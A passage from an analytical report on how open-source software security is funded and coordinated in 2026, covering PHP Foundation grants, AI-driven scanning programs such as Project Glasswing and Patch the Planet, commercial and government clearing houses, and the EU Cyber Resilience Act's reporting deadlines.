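The most important result was probably that the Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, the program that led to Calif's working attack. According to The PHP Foundation, several people could work full time on the repair only because it had the money to pay them. The podcast episode PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* also credits the funding with having PHP ready for the emergency. This is true of the ten weeks from August, but the Foundation was already paying developers in 2024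 and the fix stalled anyway, so money helped only once somebody had made the flaw a priority.

Other programming languages also have paid security staff. Alpha-Omega committed $400,000 to the Python Software Foundation in 2022, and in 2023 the foundation hired Seth Larson as its first security developer in residence and began issuing its own CVE numbers. Alpha-Omega also gave the Rust Foundation $460,000 in 2022 for a security team.

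| Project | Money | People | Term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, 2014 | A share of $3.9 million | Two full-time developers | Three years of pledges | Written security policy, code audit, larger team |
| Python, 2022 | $400,000 | One security developer | One year at first, later renewed | Own CVE numbers |
| PHP, 2026 | Probably $183,500 | One full-time post, later a second short-term one | Six months | Nearly 100 fixes in the first month |

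The PHP figure is the amount that the PHP Foundation had received from the Linux Foundation since June, according to its public accounts, and is probably the Alpha-Omega grant. If a sixth of it paid for the first month, each fix cost about $300. The true cost was higher, because this estimate excludes the AI usage that others supplied and the time maintainers spent checking the findings. The fixes still seem cheap for security repairs, although they varied in importance and maintainers would have found some of the flaws themselves.

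### Short grants and tired people

Six months is a short time for work that depends on trust and detailed knowledge. If Dusch's term began with the announcement on May 18, it ended on November 18, four weeks after the PHP2Shell release and one day before the release that closed PHP2Shell's remaining gap. If Calif had found the flaw three months later, the lead post could have been vacant during much of the repair. The PHP Foundation said in June that it wanted to keep the team going far beyond the grant. If a paid post ends, a volunteer team that has handed its reports to the engineer is worse off than before, because the volunteers have lost practice and may have taken on other duties. A two- or three-year grant would reduce this risk, as would requiring the engineer to always work alongside a volunteer.

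Paid posts also do not end burnout. PHP's developers worked through weekends and around the clock before the October release. Besides Barron, its one full-time employee, the Foundation has 14 mostly part-time contractors and an unpaid board, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). An organization that small cannot keep someone on call at all hours without repeatedly asking the same few people. A resident engineer who sends out hundreds of findings also creates more work for volunteers. Maintainers who worked with Dusch offered to check the findings themselves, and he supplied working tests to make this easier.

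Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a divide between developers whose employers, sponsors or grants pay for AI tools and those who must pay for them personally. A foundation can narrow this divide by obtaining access for a whole community. According to Daubois, PHP's team used Claude Mythos largely because of contacts made through Alpha-Omega. OpenAI also opened its restricted Daybreak Red model to the project. Such access benefits volunteers, but it makes their triage depend on companies that can withdraw it or change the price.

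### Funders and independence

The PHP Foundation's ten largest organizational donors had given about $2.05 million through its public account since late 2021. Automattic, the company behind the WordPress.com hosting service, gave $762,500 (37%), and JetBrains, which sells programming tools, gave $476,670 (23%). The German government's Sovereign Tech Fund gave about $214,000. If Automattic or JetBrains left, the Foundation would have to cut contractors or find a replacement quickly, which gives both companies influence even if they never ask for anything.

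Chainguard is a more awkward case. The Foundation's accounts list $50,000 from "The Chainguard Team" since October 2026, the month the Foundation publicly criticized the company for breaking the PHP embargo. There is no sign that the money changed the Foundation's account of what happened. But the next time a donor breaks an embargo, other vendors will watch whether the Foundation treats that donor like any other vendor. The Foundation publishes every donation, which lets outsiders judge this. A foundation could also bar fundraising staff from decisions about embargoes.

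Companies influence Kubernetes in another way, by employing the members of its security committee. Six of the ten members work for Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which all sell Kubernetes as a cloud service. These companies benefit from learning about a flaw early, and their customers benefit if the company prepares a fix before the flaw is published. Users who run Kubernetes themselves have to trust that the committee does not choose publication dates to suit the large providers. The four members from other companies and the separate public group help guard against this.

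Maintainers may also worry that a paid team will take over their decisions. PHP's formal arrangement avoids this. The security team for PHP itself runs separately from the Foundation, and the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) leaves each project to judge the reports it receives, even those the Ecosystem Security Team has already checked. In Dusch's first month, maintainers handled disclosure on their own terms and timetable, and he encountered only one negative reaction.

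A project that is free to reject the paid team's advice can also leave a serious flaw unfixed, and nobody can overrule it. A foundation could accept this for most flaws and reserve only the power to warn users publicly if a project has ignored a confirmed, serious flaw for a set number of days. The project would keep control of its code, and users could decide whether to keep running it.

### Projects without a foundation

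Paid teams mostly help projects that are already well known. Dusch's team began with the most downloaded packages and planned to scan another 250 in its second month. At that pace, it would cover about 1,550 of the several hundred thousand published PHP packages in six months. Starting with the most popular is sensible because a few packages account for most installations, though this approach misses small libraries that important programs contain but few people download directly.

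Helping every maintainer in person would be expensive. Dusch spoke to 35 maintainers in a month. At that rate, speaking once to each of 10,000 maintainers would take about 24 engineers a year. If each engineer cost around $367,000 a year, as PHP's grant seems to have, the total would be almost $9 million. That estimate is probably too high because the grant also pays for other work, but one conversation would not keep a project safe for long.

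The PHP team's mandate includes finding solutions for packages with no active maintainers, where nobody can accept a patch. Someone could publish a repaired copy under a new name, but every program that uses the old one would have to switch. A registry could instead give the name to a new maintainer, which is faster for users, but the newcomer could then publish code to all of them. A foundation that does this should at least require a second person to approve the first few releases, since taking over an abandoned package is an easy way for an attacker to reach its users.

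## Shared programs and legal deadlines

No foundation can afford an engineer for every volunteer project, so in 2026 AI companies, software vendors, banks and governments set up programs that cover hundreds of projects at once. Some help maintainers with the work. Others mainly add deadlines or increase the number of people who know about a flaw before it is fixed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly. About 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software got access first. On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more, provided that each met Anthropic's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

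At the launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund, also in credits. Together, these commitments come to about $34 in credits for every dollar in cash. Credits pay for running a model, which can sort reports or draft patches, but they don't cover the wages a volunteer loses by taking a day off work.

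Organizations with paid staff fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Customers of Claude Security, another Anthropic tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, Anthropic knew of only 97 fixes for the 1,596 flaws reported in open-source projects it had scanned itself. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process.

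Many of Anthropic's reports also leave the checking to the maintainers. By November 2, according to Anthropic's dashboard, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out without a review by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. On October 8 the company made this a regular service, OSS Scanner (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that sign up get free, periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The reports come straight from the model (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026).

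Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000, so the service shifts review work from its reviewers to the maintainers. A team with time to spare gets its findings months sooner, but a team with a backlog gets a longer queue. Curl's experience in November suggests that most of the findings will be ordinary bugs.

The model's severity ratings don't help much with the sorting. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so a maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat nearly twice as many flaws as urgent as those in Garrity's sample did. In May, reviewers mostly from outside security firms had confirmed 62.4% of the high and critical ratings they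 checked.

The number of flaws the project has fixed is unclear. Garrity found 202 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger when the company's dashboard showed 421. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity's count had reached 217 by November 11, nine days after the dashboard showed 629. The ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. Both the 217 and the 629 are below 2% of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had flagged. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

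### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), launched on June 22, reaches fewer projects but does more for each one. Its security engineers, mostly from the firm Trail of Bits, work with maintainers who want help. They ask what the project needs, then reproduce each suspected flaw, compare it with the project's threat model, remove duplicates, and write and test a patch. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. curl, Go and Python were among the first projects to take part.

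A project that Trail of Bits selects gets one engineer for a week, and its maintainers get six months of ChatGPT Pro. The firm's undated tracker allows a rough comparison with Glasswing.

| | Glasswing's open-source reports, November 2, 2026 | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 | 72 |
| Flaws reported | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Fixed by the project | 629 (12%) | 472 (23%) |
| Fixes per project | 0.9 | 6.6 |
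| Outside experts checked the report first | 37% | 100% |

The sevenfold difference in fixes per project is most likely because the program's engineers write patches as well as reports. Part of the difference may be because Trail of Bits counts "issues", which may include ordinary bugs, and because maintainers who apply for help are probably more willing to accept patches. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the 679 patches they received, and the other 207 were still open.

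The program also left 1,376 issues without patches. If the engineers spent one week on each of the 72 projects, they wrote about nine patches a week, and at that rate the remaining issues would take another 146 weeks of an engineer's time. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits praised the findings but added, "It will take us a while to get through them all." A hard flaw such as PHP2Shell, which Calif found through the program, can take one engineer far more than a week.

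In June the Atlantic Council urged AI companies not to treat open-source projects as testing grounds and to offer maintainers direct support. A week of an engineer's time is closer to direct support than a list of findings. If Anthropic paid for a week of an engineer's time for each of the 680 projects it has written to, it would need about 13 engineers for a year.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house collects unpublished flaws from many finders, sorts them and arranges fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the banks BNY and JPMorganChase used AI models to find flaws in open-source packages, but weren't equipped to fix those flaws and asked Chainguard for help. Chainguard launched its clearing house, Athena, on June 15, 2026.

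Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* describes how Athena works. Members submit flaws through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, works out when each flaw entered the code, and builds a private, repaired version that members can use for 30 days before disclosure. During that time, member security companies prepare firewall rules and other defenses. Chainguard then hands the fix to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project, which takes it to the maintainers. On disclosure day, Chainguard's other customers get the repaired version too. Everyone else depends on the open-source project's own release and on whoever packages it, though Chainguard publishes patch files for flaws that affect only old versions.

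Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, focuses on companies that cannot easily move to a new release. Its engineers backport fixes to the versions customers already run. One tier is sold by annual subscription, and the other was at first open only to financial firms. IBM has since offered the subscription free to more than 185 universities and about 100 nonprofits and think tanks.

Both services depart from the older embargo rules. Members of the linux-distros mailing list may not send their customers a fix before publication, and flaws reported there stay secret for at most 14 days. Athena gives its members fixes before publication and keeps flaws secret for about twice as long.

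Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* defends sharing fixes before publication, but only with people the clearing house can vet. In the company's own experiments, an advisory became a working exploit in under an hour. Few owners of affected systems can update that fast, so the safest time to protect them is before publication. Vetting is needed because an attacker could also read an early fix. The company adds that with a large clearing house, volunteers hear from one recognized security team instead of thirty strangers.

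In *Security and Vendor response*, written for the British open-technology body OpenUK, Saini accepts that this reasoning is "not obviously wrong" but objects to who benefits. Volunteers wrote the software for everyone, yet companies that pay or pass a vetting process get its fixes first, and the project gets them afterwards. Access to the models that find the flaws is also restricted. A hospital or a volunteer-run website then depends on commercial arrangements it has no part in.

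The rediscovery model used earlier for embargoes can show when the public as a whole gains. Suppose that a fix is ready today, that attackers can use it on the day it comes out, and that owners take 14 days to install it. If the project publishes at once, every machine is exposed for 14 days. If a clearing house holds the fix for 30 days, its members update in time and are never exposed. Everyone else is still exposed for 14 days after publication, and also for any part of the 30 days in which an attacker has found the flaw independently. With a chance of rediscovery *r* per day, that adds on average

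30 − (1 − exp(−30*r*))/*r* days

At the lower rate estimated from Samba's duplicates, 0.0045 a day, outsiders are exposed for 1.9 extra days, and average exposure falls only if the clearing house protects more than about 12% of the machines. At the higher rate of 0.029 a day, outsiders are exposed for ten extra days, and the clearing house has to protect more than 42% of the machines to reduce average exposure.

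The calculation is somewhat unfair to clearing houses, because most people who rediscover a flaw report it instead of attacking, and members like Cloudflare can protect websites whose owners never joined. But the people left out are worse off in every version of the model, and members' gains don't help them. A shorter hold would harm them less, and large companies with automated systems should not need 30 days to install a finished repair.

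Collecting thousands of secret findings in one place creates a further danger. Chainguard says that findings pass through Athena quickly, so only those still under embargo could leak, and that a growing pool would be a sign of failure. Saini reports that Athena's total of processed findings rose from 20,000 to 40,000 in about three weeks, or almost 1,000 a day. At that rate, the pool would hold nearly 29,000 findings if each stayed for 30 days. Many were probably duplicates or already fixed, so the real number should be much lower. It still matters who guards the pool, and in October Chainguard released PHP's fix hours before the agreed time, a decision that Barnes and PHP's developers criticized.

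Vendors could settle much of the argument by publishing how long the public waits for a fix after members have it, and what share of findings the original projects fix. Saini found that no vendor published either figure. Chainguard promised in the summer to publish the share that reaches the original projects, and advised customers to distrust any clearing house that boasts about the size of its pool. Athena's own web page advertises 21,175 "validated zero days".

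### Akrites

Akrites is arguably the shared program most intended to help volunteers, because it aims to get fixes into the original projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on June 25 with 19 founding members, including Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Chainguard. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, so the founders alone should supply 19 to 190. These engineers check the reports, test the proposed patches and send them to the maintainers, who decide what to accept.

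When a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish the fix itself. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' technical head, told Infosecurity Magazine that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. AI companies' scanning services can't help those projects unless someone is there to accept a patch.

For active projects, the limit is again review time. Robinson wants the system to produce "dozens to hundreds" of patches a day. If it sent out 100 and each took an hour to review, maintainers would together need 100 hours a day to review them. A tested patch from a known team is easier to review than a stranger's report, but someone still has to review it.

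Akrites also ranks incoming reports partly by its members' lists of issues, so a paying bank's concerns can come before those of a small project. OpenUK adds that a confidential program funded by vendors fits badly with open source's habit of working in public. Confidentiality is easier to defend at Akrites than at Athena, since a project needs some privacy while its maintainers write a fix. Publishing the ranking rules and the number of finished fixes would answer much of the criticism without revealing any vulnerabilities.

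### Gold Eagle

The US government runs its own clearing house, Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced it on July 14. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, set priorities and pass information about fixes to government and industry.

Gold Eagle has no new legal powers. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it relies on the existing authorities and budgets of the Treasury, the Department of War and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and companies take part voluntarily. It therefore cannot force companies to report flaws or volunteers to fix them. The order also gives roles to the National Cyber Director and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Steptoe. The announcement did not name the participating companies, which Mayer Brown (2026) lists as one of several gaps. McDonald Hopkins'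 *Gold Eagle Initiative* adds that the public could not use the system.

In practice, Gold Eagle seems to be mostly a sorting tool. It works inside VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for vulnerability reports, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Akrites is building on the same platform, so the two could exchange reports fairly easily. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in flaws but gave no numbers, and no count of fixes seems to have appeared by early December.

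Volunteers benefit if the program stops several agencies from reporting the same bug. However, the announcement offers them no money or engineers, and more officials will know about unfixed flaws. One of the agencies involved, the NSA, uses software flaws to gather intelligence, which gives maintainers outside the United States, such as curl's founder in Sweden, a reason to prefer receiving reports directly.

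### The EU's reporting deadlines

Unlike all these programs, the Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation that companies have to obey. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

Manufacturers must report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. Sorena AI's *Reporting Obligations* (2026) gives the order of the reports, and Article 14 of the regulation sets out their contents.

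| When | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of learning of it | An early warning that the attack or incident has happened |
| Within 72 hours of learning of it | A general description, and what the manufacturer has done and users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or stopgap exists, for a flaw; a month after the 72-hour report, for an incident | A final report |

A company files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, instead of writing to several national authorities (ENISA, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The reporting duty also covers products that have been on the market for years (Citadelo, 2026).

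Most flaws are exempt because nobody has attacked them. Flaws that the manufacturer patched before any attack are also exempt, according to TechTarget. Attacks that a manufacturer knew about before September 11 don't count either, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

Volunteers are mostly exempt too. The regulation covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it as part of a business, and people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under it. A maintainer who sells a product based on the project can count as that product's manufacturer, as can any company that builds curl or PHP into something it sells.

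Open-source "stewards" fall in between. They are organizations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. They must report attacks and incidents only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). They must also have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. An individual cannot be a steward, because the definition covers only legal entities.

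Sources disagree on when stewards must start reporting. TechTarget includes them from September 2026, whereas ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that manufacturers must report from then and stewards "once applicable". ENISA's wording fits the regulation better, because the stewards' duty is in Article 24, which does not take effect until December 2027. Stewards' liability to fines is easy to misread because a correction in July 2025 changed the exemptions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*. Fines for everyone else also seem to start only in December 2027.

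PHP2Shell, which came five weeks after the reporting duties began, shows that the 24-hour rule can be hard to apply. Attackers were trying the flaw, but nobody could name a real victim. A company that sold a product containing PHP had to decide whether probing servers or breaking into decoys counted as "using" the flaw. ComplexDiscovery expects disputes over when a manufacturer became aware of an attack, so a cautious company will probably report early and keep records.

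The deadlines may affect even volunteers who are exempt from them. Suppose 200 manufacturers use a library under attack, and each asks the library's maintainers for details to include in its 72-hour report. At ten minutes per answer, the maintainers would spend about 33 hours on email instead of writing the fix. A project can avoid most of this work by posting one public page about the flaw and sending everyone there.

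The reports also spread knowledge of flaws that may not be fixed yet. The first warning goes to ENISA and a national response team, which normally passes it to the teams of other countries. If ENISA and the teams of all 27 member states received a report, and each had the 1% chance of leaking it assumed earlier for PHP's vendors, the chance of a leak would be about 25%. A national team can hold a report back on security grounds, and the European Commission set the conditions for this in December 2025. A leak would also do less harm than one at Athena, because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.

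There is little experience with the duties so far. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirmed that they took effect on September 11, although ComplexDiscovery described the platform as unfinished. By early December, no official figures seem to have come out on the number of reports or how quickly fixes followed.

The part of the regulation that could help volunteers most does not apply until December 2027. Article 13 will then require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell whoever maintains it and to share the code for any fix it has written, which some companies now keep to themselves. Maintainers would still have to review these fixes, and 200 manufacturers could send 200 different patches for the same flaw unless a body like Akrites combines them first.
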